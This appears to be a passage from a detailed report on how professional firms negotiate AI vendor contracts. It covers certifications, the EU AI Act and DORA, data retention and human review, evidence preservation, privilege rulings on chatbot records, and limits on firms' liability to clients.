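| SOC 2 | A company's controls for security and, if it chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity | Normally no |
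| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | No |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages the risks of its AI systems | No, though it checks that the company has a process for testing |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards in AI agents, including tests of hallucinations and of the actions agents take | Yes, on the auditor's tests |

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed the SOC 2 report. A Type II report, the kind Harvey promises, covers whether the company designed its controls properly and whether they worked over a period of months. A law firm can learn from it whether departing employees lost their access on time. An optional part on processing integrity covers whether processing is complete and accurate, but the auditor judges the system against the company's own commitments, so a vendor that never committed to accurate answers will not fail for giving wrong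 ones. The firm should read the scope of the report before relying on it.

ISO 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess the effects of its systems, plan how to test them, and decide what to tell users and how to communicate incidents. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. Certification is evidence that a company is well organised, but the standard sets no maximum error rate, so one certified vendor's product could make five times as many mistakes as another's.

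AIUC-1 comes closest to what a professional firm needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements include independent testing for hallucinations and unsafe use of tools, with the technical tests repeated at least every quarter, which suits products that change often. However, the tests use the auditor's scenarios, so a good result for a customer-service agent is weak evidence that it can read a trust deed. The start-up also earns money from the insurance that certification supports, which gives it a reason to make the tests predict losses but also a reason to certify many customers.

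A vendor's certificate gives the firm a contractual claim only if the vendor promises in the contract to maintain it. Harvey promises outside assessments at least once a year under SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, or an equivalent if it drops one of them. OpenAI makes a weaker commitment, stating that it has completed audits and promising a copy of the most recent report. Its preview features have not had the same auditing. Neither vendor promises certification under an AI-specific standard. Insurers already ask firms about the firms' own controls, and may come to demand such certification from vendors.

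### What the EU AI Act adds

For some products, an application vendor could use the EU AI Act to get the information and help it needs from a model developer. Article 25 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines by how a system is used. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component, including a model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

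Few professional tools are high-risk under the Act. It lists AI that helps judges to research and interpret the law, and similar tools for arbitrators and mediators, but not research tools for law firms, tax calculations or general business analysis. A consultancy that screens job applicants for a client would be using a high-risk system. So would many hospitals, because the category covers AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and systems that prioritise emergency patients.

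For those systems, Article 13 also entitles the user to much of the information that the vendors' standard terms leave out. The provider must give a hospital, for example, instructions that state the accuracy the system achieved in testing and the known circumstances in which it may create risks.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

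The category also depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A developer that says its general assistant is not for diagnosis or treatment can argue that it has not put a medical device on the market. If a hospital then adapts the assistant for that purpose, Article 25 may treat the hospital as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The developer would normally have to cooperate with the hospital, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. OpenAI could try to rely on its sentence about medical use in this way, although the sentence does not mention the Act.

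Article 53 has a wider reach and has applied since 2 August 2025. The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that intend to build the model into their own systems documentation that gives them a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, its release date, the form and size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

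The minimum list contains no error rates. The Act requires evaluation results for the most powerful models, but the developer prepares them for the EU's AI Office, not for its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules. Under the code, a company building on a model can request further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. If a developer refuses to provide its documentation, the company can complain to the AI Office.

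A firm's right to the Article 53 documents depends on how it obtains its AI. Harvey has this right, and so does a law firm in the EU that builds its own platform on a developer's model, because the Act treats a company that puts a system into service for its own use as a provider. Such a law firm also takes on a provider's duties, though these are light for a system that is not high-risk. A firm that only subscribes to Harvey or ChatGPT has no right to the documents.

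### Public buyers and banks

Public bodies have tried to obtain similar rights by contract. In March 2025 a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, provide technical documentation, keep logs, allow human oversight and cooperate with audits. The buyer can therefore examine how the system works as well as how the supplier protects data.

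The clauses are voluntary, and they leave liability to the rest of the contract. A public hospital that used them could learn a lot about a tool and still recover only a year's fees if it failed. A private practice can copy the text for free without permission, and the lighter version would be a good starting point for negotiation. A vendor may not accept it, though, because the clauses were written for buyers who can make acceptance a condition of the tender.

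Even a very large buyer does not always obtain more transparency. Under the April 2026 edition of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, an agency gets a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service. If OpenAI weakens its security, the agency has five business days from learning of the update to decide whether to leave. A commercial customer under the May 2025 text has five business days from the update itself, though it may not have heard about it. But the clause on yearly audit reports and the disclaimer of accuracy are unchanged, and the government agreement contains no right to accuracy tests or to notice of every new model.

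Banks have obtained better terms because the law requires them to demand them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Under Article 30, every contract they sign with a technology supplier must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets, require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service, and give the financial company and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit.

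A vendor that refuses these terms cannot lawfully supply such a function, so a bank does not have to persuade the vendor that they are reasonable. DORA focuses on keeping systems running and secure, and it lets the parties choose the performance targets. A bank could include a maximum error rate, but Article 30 does not require one.

Law firms, medical practices and ordinary consultancies are outside DORA. So are auditors, though Article 58 required the Commission to review by January 2026 whether to include them. For now, DORA is more likely to burden a professional firm than to help it. If a consultancy runs an AI system for a bank on a continuing basis, for example, the bank may have to demand audit rights over the system, and the consultancy will need matching rights from its own vendor. If it bought the AI on standard terms, it will have promised the bank an inspection that it cannot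 arrange. The consultancy should therefore secure audit rights from the vendor before signing the contract with the bank.

Professional firms may gain indirectly from what banks require of vendors. A vendor that has prepared audit reports, change notices and an inspection procedure to satisfy banks can offer them to a law firm at little extra cost. A mid-sized firm could ask whether the vendor has terms for financial customers, and request the parts on notice and performance. Small practices could seek the same terms through a professional body, or by buying together, as American hospitals have long done for medical supplies.

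## Data-use clauses: training, retention and the records needed to prove an error

Vendors promise firms much more about confidentiality than about accuracy. The strictest confidentiality terms require the vendor to delete the user's prompts and the model's outputs. If an output later turns out to be wrong, the firm may have no record of it.

### Four permissions

Suppose a lawyer uploads a confidential draft merger agreement and asks an AI tool which clauses a change of ownership would trigger. The vendor may want permission to do four things.

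- *Training.* The vendor uses the text to adjust a model that serves other customers. The model might later repeat details of the merger, and the vendor could not easily remove them.
- *Running the service.* The vendor processes the agreement to answer the question.
- *Collecting usage data.* The vendor records that the lawyer made 40 queries on a Sunday night and which features she used, but not the words.
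- *Human review.* Someone at the vendor or its supplier reads the exchange, usually because software has flagged it as possible misuse.

A vendor that promises "We never train on your data" can still store a merger agreement for a month and let its staff read it, because the promise covers only training.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the firm's content | Barred | Barred unless the customer explicitly agrees | Barred for Harvey and its subprocessors |
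| Running the service | To perform the contract | To provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse | To provide the service, fix technical problems and obey the law |
| Usage data | No separate clause in the commercial terms | To manage and operate the service | To develop, improve, support and operate the service |
| Human review | For its newest models, if software flags potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing | Possible for flagged content, but not under zero data retention, with one exception | None by model suppliers, except under "Covered AI Services" |

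The training bans differ in wording. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars the company from using content "to develop or improve the Services" without the customer's explicit agreement, and ConductAtlas quotes the same sentence from the current text. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers also bars the company from training "any models" on their content or using it for commercial advantage. The standard wording probably bars training too, but OpenAI could argue that an internal research model is not one of "the Services". A firm can ask for the government wording to rule out that argument.

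Harvey defines usage data to exclude queries, answers and uploaded documents. The data can still be sensitive, since a sudden increase in use by a firm's insolvency team might suggest that a client is in financial trouble. Harvey may share usage data containing a firm's confidential information only under its confidentiality clause or after aggregating and anonymising it.

Thomson Reuters has a broader permission to use prompts and outputs, but not uploaded documents, to evaluate whether its AI remains "safe, ethical and effective". A summary of an uploaded document can reveal much of its contents, so excluding documents protects less than it appears to. But the clause also lets the vendor look for mistakes in real work. A vendor that never sees the answers its customers receive has to find errors through its own tests or wait for complaints.

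Reporting a bad answer can expose a client's facts, because the lawyer may paste them into the report. Harvey's definition of feedback excludes the customer's content. Anthropic's clause has no such exclusion and lets the company use feedback "without obligation". Anthropic's confidentiality clause should still protect the client's facts, but it is safer to leave them out of the report.

### Enterprise terms and the wider market

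These terms look very different from those in the TermScout survey, where vendors claimed data rights beyond what the service needed in 92% of AI contracts. Mack adds that many of the contracts let vendors retrain models on customers' data or use it for competitive intelligence.

What the survey counted may explain part of the difference. Harvey's right to improve its product with usage data arguably goes beyond delivering the service, so a contract could fall within the 92% and still ban all training on client documents. The rest is probably because law firms and hospitals cannot easily buy a product that the vendor trains on their clients' confidential information, so a vendor that wants their business has to give up the right to do so.

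The same company can offer different data protections in its business and consumer terms. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of February 2025 allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose data to third parties. An employee who pastes a client's letter into a personal account therefore loses the protections the firm has paid for.

### Retention and human review

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which excludes their content from these logs. Even then, some API features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, keep content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps for manual review any images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which a criminal defence practice or a paediatric clinic should know before it uploads evidence or clinical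 photographs.

Anthropic tightened its retention rules in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention by default for that model and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The company keeps content longer if it is investigating a safety concern or the law requires it. It requires retention because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, a hacker might split an attack into 50 harmless-looking questions, and Anthropic would miss the pattern if it deleted each question after answering it.

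On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic introduced the rule, Harvey added a category called "Extended AI Features" to its service terms, which it later renamed "Covered AI Services". The September version of the clause lets subprocessors retain client material, review it for safety and store it outside the firm's chosen region. This overrides Harvey's ordinary promise that model suppliers will neither retain content nor log it for human review, but it does not change the ban on training. Harvey announced a further revision for 15 November, so firms should check which version applies to them.

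Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026), a customer guide last updated in July, lists only Fable 5 in this category. Data sent to it goes to the United States, and the service does not comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. According to the guide, Anthropic's staff have no default access. A small group of approved reviewers can read content that software flags for potential serious harm, using tools that prevent copying, and Anthropic logs every access. These safeguards are substantial, but they appear in the guide, as does the 30-day limit, and the clause sets no maximum period.

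Customers resisted the retention rule, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, saw an opportunity to compete for them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' policies in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the kind of activity.

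Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers will be able to keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, where their own staff will review anything the software flags. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including KPMG, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models, and some products built on Claude may extend that option to their own customers. A law firm using Harvey should ask whether Harvey can offer it.

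Large buyers won a significant change to a developer's data terms within a few months. They could switch to a rival supplier, and many had regulators who would not let them concede. Firms that want promises about accuracy have less leverage because no major developer offers them as standard.

### What the choice means for a firm bound by secrecy

Professional secrecy rules allow a firm to use outside suppliers. American lawyers, for example, must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information, and firms have long stored email and documents with technology companies that owe them a duty of confidence. Storing data for thirty days on similar terms adds a modest risk. Human review is harder to accept, because someone outside the firm may read the client's confidential information for the developer's purposes.

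Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero* predicts that some types of legal work will trigger more reviews than others. A lawyer defending an alleged hacker will ask about malicious code, and a toxicologist will ask about lethal doses. A conveyancer's questions are much less likely to trigger a safety system. It would therefore make sense to block these models only for certain kinds of matter.

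In Harvey, a firm's administrators can switch on Covered AI Services for a workspace. Someone in IT could therefore change how the firm treats every client's information while believing they were only adding a better model. Whoever is responsible for confidentiality should make the decision, and will also need to check what clients have agreed to. An American firm that handles patients' records for a hospital should not send them to Fable 5 through Harvey under the settings described in the July guide.

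### Why deletion makes an error harder to prove

Harvey lets firms set retention periods as short as three hours, and users can delete their data at any time. A short period limits what a hacker could steal, but clients usually discover professional mistakes much later. English law generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract or negligence, and sometimes up to 15 for negligence when the damage was hidden. If an accountant's tool applies the wrong tax rate in March 2026 and the client sues in 2030, a vendor that keeps logs for even 30 days will have deleted the relevant one about four years earlier.

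Running the question again will not replace the missing record, because the model may give a different answer and the vendor may have retired the version that made the mistake. The firm has the burden of proving its claim against the vendor, so missing evidence helps the vendor.

A firm needs somewhat different evidence to show that the vendor broke its contract and to show that it took reasonable care itself.

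| What to keep | Use in a claim against the vendor | Use in defending a client's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the documents supplied with it | Answers the argument that the firm gave the tool bad facts | Shows that the question was sensible |
| The original output, including its links | Proves the error | Shows what the reviewer had to check |
| The product, model version, settings and time | Ties the error to a version, which an expert may be able to rerun | Shows that staff used an approved tool |
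| The vendor's terms and documentation on that date | Proves what the vendor promised | Shows what warnings the firm had received |
| The reviewer's name, checks and corrections | Answers the objection that nobody checked | Is the main evidence of care |
| The advice as sent | Links the error to the loss | Shows whether the error reached the client |

For an AI agent, the firm also needs a log of each action and the permissions the agent had at the time. A firm-wide list of errors would help to prove a pattern, which a single client's file cannot do.

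The model version may be the hardest item to get. OpenAI gives many API models dated names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which a firm's own software can record with each answer. An application vendor may be less precise. Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* identifies the models Harvey runs through Amazon and Google only as the "Gemini and Claude series". A firm could ask its vendor to attach the exact version to every output.

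Much of the conflict disappears if the vendor deletes its copy and the firm keeps one in the client's file. Storage costs little, since 100,000 answers a year at 20 kilobytes each take up about two gigabytes. The firm could keep the records behind any advice it sent for as long as it keeps the rest of the file, and let records of abandoned experiments expire. The developers' new safety systems may also help, because they store activity data in the customer's own cloud account.

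The business products already give firms some of the access they need. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise administrators retrieve users' content and see logs of their activity, though it does not promise to preserve content in beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* give Team and Enterprise customers access to and control over their users' data. Under Harvey's service terms, the firm's retention setting does not apply to some features, so a firm should test what it can export.

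A firm that leaves a vendor after a serious error should export everything first. Harvey deletes remaining content within 30 days of termination unless the customer instructs otherwise. OpenAI returns or deletes personal data as the customer instructs.

If only the firm has a copy, the vendor may question whether it is genuine. A digital fingerprint would settle this. When the tool produces an answer, the vendor's software would calculate a short code from the text and a random number. The vendor would keep only the code, and the firm would keep the text and the number. Changing even a comma would produce a different code, so a later match would show that the firm had not altered its copy. The vendor could not read the client's information from the code.

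Records can also hurt a firm. A log might show that a lawyer approved 30 citations in 40 seconds without opening any of them. A careless firm may therefore prefer short retention, but American courts expect parties to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee litigation. If a federal judge finds that a party deleted electronic records to deprive its opponent of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. A firm that keeps records for only three hours needs a way to suspend deletion on the same day it foresees a dispute.

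### Courts can override a deletion promise

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order arose from copyright cases that the New York Times and others had brought against the company. It covered ChatGPT's consumer plans, its Team plan for small organisations (now called Business) and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. For several months, OpenAI had to keep even conversations that a small practice on the Team plan had deleted, although the practice had nothing to do with the litigation. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

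The court also ordered OpenAI to give the claimants 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order on 5 January 2026. The copyright claims were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance. Contracts generally allow for such orders. Anthropic, for example, must destroy a customer's confidential information on request, except what it keeps to comply with the law, and must give notice of a compelled disclosure unless the law forbids it.

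Opponents may also seek the records directly from the firm or its client. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) describes chatbot records as an emerging source of evidence in civil litigation. Legal privilege partly determines whether a party can withhold them, and American judges have disagreed about how it applies to AI.

In the best-known decision, *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports on his possible defence, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy gave Heppner no reasonable expectation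 of confidentiality, and because he had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff thought the last point perhaps a closer call, but noted that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude and that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply because his lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

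AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs Rakoff's ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result on the day Rakoff announced his. The claimant, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare her civil case. The judge protected her material as work product, reasoning that AI programs are tools, not people, so using one had not disclosed anything to an opponent. Gil (2026), writing in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that a Texas court also protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

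These trial court rulings do not bind other judges. They differ partly on whether work product protection requires a lawyer's involvement. Rakoff said it does and declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents that a party prepares for itself, which supports the Michigan result.

Commentators also dispute whether typing into an AI system is more like confiding in a third party or using a word processor. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company serving courts, criticised Rakoff's decision in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision. Rakoff answered the word-processor comparison by saying that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either.

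A professional firm is in a stronger position than Heppner. Anthropic's commercial terms ban training on the customer's content and treat it as confidential, which removes much of the reason for finding that Heppner had no expectation of confidentiality. English law allows someone to share a privileged document in confidence for a limited purpose without losing privilege against everyone else, as the Court of Appeal held in *Gotha City v Sotheby's* (1998). A vendor's right to retain and read content gives an opponent an argument against privilege, though probably a weak one if strict confidentiality terms apply.

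Protection also depends on who writes the prompt. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts that lawyers had written while investigating a claim as opinion work product, which is especially well protected. Rakoff left open whether a client who uses AI at a lawyer's direction might be protected, by analogy with *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer advise a client.

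Accountants working without a lawyer have less privilege protection than lawyers do. *Protecting Privilege in the Age of AI* (Hernandez, 2026) describes AI tools as part of daily practice for tax lawyers, accountants and their shared clients. American federal law recognises no general accountant-client privilege, only a limited one for tax advice that does not apply in criminal cases. An opponent may therefore be able to obtain an accountant's prompts when a lawyer's prompts on the same problem are protected.

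A firm may also need its client's permission to use the records against a vendor. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal confidential information to defend against a client's claim, but this exception does not clearly cover a separate claim by the firm against its vendor. The prompt that proves the vendor's breach may contain the client's merger plans or medical history, and using it as evidence, even in private arbitration, would disclose that information to the vendor and the arbitrator.

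## What firms may pass on to their clients

A firm that cannot recover its loss from a vendor may try to limit what it owes its client. Whether it can do so depends largely on its profession.

| Profession | Can it limit its liability to a client in advance? |
|---|---|
| American lawyers | In most states, only if another lawyer represents the client in making the agreement |
| Solicitors' firms in England and Wales | Only above a minimum of £2 million or £3 million per claim |
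| Accountants, for work other than audits | Usually |
| Consultants | Usually |
| Auditors of companies listed in the United States | No |
| Doctors | Generally not for injuries caused by negligence |

### American lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which each state can adopt or change. Model Rule 1.8(h)(1) forbids lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance "unless the client is independently represented in making the agreement". The Law for Lawyers Today's *Rule 1.8(h)* (2023) counted about 28 states that use this wording, seven that also require the law to permit the agreement, and nine that ban such agreements outright. New York bans them because they are "likely to undermine competent and diligent representation", according to the official comment on its rule, quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 969*.

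The condition is hard to meet. ALPS Insurance's *Are We Out of the Woods Yet?* points out that another lawyer must actually represent the client, so advising the client to see one is not enough. Someone who wants a will would have to pay a second lawyer to negotiate with the first. A large company probably meets the condition if its in-house lawyers negotiate the engagement letter.

A law firm cannot limit its liability to clients through a standard letter, even with a generous cap. Hinderks (2025), in *Dear Ethics Lawyer*, considers a firm with $25 million of malpractice insurance that wants to limit its liability to that amount, and concludes that it may do so only if the client has independent representation. A firm therefore cannot copy its AI vendor's cap of twelve months' fees into its standard letters.

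Regulators also judge a clause by its effect rather than its wording. The State Bar of Michigan treats a clause that shortens the time a client has to sue as a limit on liability. According to The Law for Lawyers Today, lawyers in Illinois who advise on insurance or investment products cannot simply agree with the client that the advice is not legal advice. A law firm that gave clients a chatbot and copied the vendors' usual statement that output is not legal advice into its own terms could face the same objection.

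The rule covers agreements made before a mistake, but a firm can settle with a client afterwards. In *EAP 2025-11* (2025), the Rhode Island Ethics Advisory Panel approved a settlement offered by a client who had outside counsel. The client would drop a malpractice claim in return for a payment and free work on the rest of the case.

This rule can leave American lawyers paying for other advisers' mistakes. Suppose an accountant and a law firm both miss an error in an AI-generated valuation, and their client loses $10 million. If the law makes each adviser liable for the whole loss, but the accountant's engagement letter caps the accountant's liability at $1 million, the client can pursue the law firm for the other $9 million.

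### What ABA Formal Opinion 512 requires

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, but courts and state regulators may refer to it when judging what a lawyer should have done.

Under the opinion's guidance on competence, lawyers should understand a tool's abilities and limits, and how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of documents may be able to check less of its later work. The results of a 300-question trial could therefore help a firm defend itself against a client as well as enforce a warranty.

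Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter information about the case into a tool that learns from its users' inputs, because the tool might reveal it to others. The lawyer has to explain the risks, the benefits and what kind of information is involved. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Enterprise terms that ban training remove much of the reason for requiring consent, but the lawyer has to check that the terms include such a ban. With any tool, the lawyer must answer truthfully if the client asks about AI, and must consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision.

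A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time spent. If AI cuts a five-hour task to one hour, at $500 an hour the bill falls from $2,500 to $500, while the client's possible loss from an error stays the same. If a tool charges per use, the lawyer can pass on the cost of using it for that client's work, but should normally treat a general subscription as overhead.

Firms can still raise their fees to spread the cost of errors that harm a few clients across all of them. If a firm with 1,000 matters a year expects $200,000 of losses that neither its vendor nor its insurer will pay, it could recover them by charging $200 more per matter. Rule 1.8(h) does not prevent this, though fees must be reasonable and competitors may charge less.

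### Solicitors in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) lets firms limit their liability to clients, but not below the minimum insurance they must carry. The SRA's *Indemnity Insurance Rules* require companies and limited liability partnerships to insure for at least £3 million per claim, and other firms for at least £2 million. There is no exception for AI, so a clause limiting liability for AI errors to £500,000 would break the rules.

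A cap above the floor is not automatically valid. The SRA's *Adequate and appropriate indemnity insurance* says that caps should be fair in the client's circumstances, take account of the client's best interests and reflect the balance of power and knowledge between the two sides. The client must be able to understand the cap's effect. The SRA does not expect to see caps "as a matter of routine", which is hard to reconcile with a standard clause in every letter.

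In *Limitations on liability for law firms?*, written for the insurance broker Howden, Sheona Wood of the law firm DWF warns that a cap set at the minimum may fail if the firm could have foreseen a larger loss. A firm that uses AI to review contracts for the £50 million sale of a business would have trouble defending a £3 million cap it had never discussed with the client. Wood recommends that firms negotiate the clause and record the negotiation or, if they can't negotiate, point the clause out to the client and get the client to sign it.

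She also reports that in 2021 a firm and a solicitor were fined for trying to exclude liability and shorten the time for claims. Maher, in *A case of over-zealous prosecution*, thinks the restriction on limiting liability needs review, because an insurer can sometimes treat several similar claims as one. Suppose a partnership's faulty AI tool costs ten clients £1 million each. If the insurer can treat the claims as one, a minimum policy pays £2 million in total and the partners owe the other £8 million, yet the rules would not let them cap any client's claim below £2 million. Maher's objection is serious for firms that use the same tool on many matters. But lowering that minimum cap would shift the £8 million loss to clients who did not choose the tool, so buying more insurance seems the better answer.

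### Accountants and consultants

Accountants have much more freedom. Journal of Accountancy's *How risk allocation provisions can mitigate risk* (2021) describes the usual American terms. The firm caps its liability at a multiple of its fee and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. For work other than audits and similar assurance, it may also ask the client to indemnify it against any third-party claim. The article's author worked for CNA, whose group insures many American accountants and would otherwise have to pay some of the claims these clauses prevent.

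In Britain, *Limiting liability to non-audit clients*, guidance from the accountants' professional body ACCA, says that firms more commonly cap their liability at a fixed sum, and that a higher cap is more likely to be enforceable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a firm from limiting its liability to a consumer below the price of the work, and ACCA suggests that price as the minimum cap for every client.

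Suppose an accountant's AI tool uses last year's tax rate, leaving the client with £400,000 in penalties and interest. If the fee was £10,000 and the engagement letter validly caps liability at three times the fee, the client recovers £30,000 and bears the other £370,000. If AI lets the accountant do the same work for £4,000, the cap falls to £12,000 and the client bears £388,000. Clients who benefit from lower fees should therefore ask for a cap set at a fixed sum, or for a higher multiple.

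Courts do not enforce every cap on liability. The Journal of Accountancy, drawing on a 2019 decision by a Georgia appeals court, advises American firms to put the clause under its own heading and in distinctive type, and suggests having clients initial it.

Management consultants generally have no regulator that controls their liability caps, so ordinary contract law applies. For reports, code and other work that a supplier produces with AI, Morgan Lewis proposes dividing the risk according to who controls it. A consultancy would be responsible for a security flaw in the code it delivered, and the client for the consequences of changing the code without retesting it. The first remedy would be to correct or redo the work. Like the refunds some consultants have given, this is adequate if the client finds the mistake before acting on it, but does little for a client that has already bought a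 company on the basis of the faulty work.

This division is sensible as long as the client can review the output. A bank can check a consultancy's financial model, but the owner of a small shop may have hired an adviser because she could not read a balance sheet. If the letter makes her responsible for reviewing the output, it gives her the task she was paying the adviser to do.

### Auditors

Investors and lenders rely on audits, so regulators restrict what an auditor can agree with the company it audits. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies that sell securities to the public, say in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) that an auditor is not independent if the client agrees to protect it from liability for its own negligence. An auditor whose AI tool overlooks a suspicious payment therefore cannot make the client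 bear the cost.

The staff also object to a clause that protects the auditor only against knowing misrepresentations by the client's management. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose ethical rules cover audits of private companies, accepts that clause. But under its *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), an auditor loses its independence if it promises to indemnify the client for losses related to the client's own acts.

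According to *Auditor Independence* (2024), the SEC alleged that the accounting firm Prager Metis had included indemnities in its letters for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations between about December 2017 and October 2020. The case ended in a settlement.

Banks themselves have a duty to refuse some limits on their auditors' liability. Grier (2022), in *Limited Liability Provisions in Audit Engagement Letters*, explains that American bank regulators consider it unsafe for a bank to release its auditor from liability or limit its own remedies against the auditor, though they make an exception for punitive damages. Grier, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, wrote that examiners were seeing more of these clauses. The regulators' advice does not cover consulting, so a bank could accept a cap on an accounting firm's liability for AI consulting that it would have to reject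 for the same firm's audit.

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 allows an auditor to limit its liability for one financial year at a time, but only if the shareholders approve and the limit is fair and reasonable.

### Doctors

Doctors can pass on very little. The British ban on excluding liability for negligent death or injury applies to them, and most NHS patients have no contract with the hospital. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient gave up the right to sue for negligence, and other American courts have often followed that decision.

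A patient who consents to the use of AI does not consent to carelessness, but the consent may help the doctor answer a complaint that nobody explained how the hospital would reach a diagnosis or handle the patient's data.

### AI clauses in engagement letters

Firms have begun to mention AI in their engagement letters, but the clauses differ widely in what they do. The table shows how each clause affects the outcome if a client later sues for negligence.

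| Clause | Example | Effect on a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "We may use AI to prepare documents." | Very little. The firm still owes reasonable care. |
| Consent | "You agree that we may enter your accounts into this tool." | None, though it helps the firm answer a claim for breach of confidence. |
| Limit on scope | "We will check 1,000 of the 20,000 contracts by hand." | Can defeat a claim about work the firm never agreed to do. |
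| Limit on liability | "We will pay no more than £5 million." | Reduces the damages, if the law and professional rules allow it. |

Advice to American accountants on disclosing AI use to clients has been cautious because they have no controlling standard. CalCPA's *The CPA's AI Checklist* says that not every use needs disclosure and that the key question is whether the AI deals with clients directly. *Drafting an AI policy that actually works* (Journal of Accountancy, July 2026) suggests that firms consider adding disclosure language to all their letters. Disclosure prevents a client from saying that the firm hid its methods, and it may satisfy the developer's usage policy.

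An engagement letter can also create a new obligation. If it promises that "a qualified accountant reviews all AI output" and nobody reviewed the client's tax return, the client may be able to sue for breach of that promise without proving what a competent accountant would have done. A firm should therefore describe only the checks it will make.

Journal of Accountancy's *Should I disclose my use of gen AI to clients?* points accountants to the ABA's opinion and its warning against boilerplate consent. A specific consent would name the tool, the information that will go into it and how long the vendor can keep that information. The firm may have to ask again if it switches on a feature with longer retention. American tax preparers need particular care because federal law makes unauthorized disclosure of tax return information a crime and sometimes requires the taxpayer's written consent.

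*Limits on scope.* The contract review in the table shows what this clause can achieve. At ten minutes per contract, lawyers would need about 3,300 hours to read all 20,000 contracts and about 170 hours to read a sample of 1,000. If the AI misreads 1% of the contracts, the lawyers would expect to find ten errors in their sample, leaving about 190 in the contracts they did not read. A client that understands this may reasonably prefer the cheaper review and accept the risk.

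The clause would not protect lawyers who checked their 1,000 contracts badly, or who found 200 errors and said nothing. The ABA's model rules let lawyers limit the scope of their work only if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. Hinderks confirms that such a limit does not fall under Rule 1.8(h).

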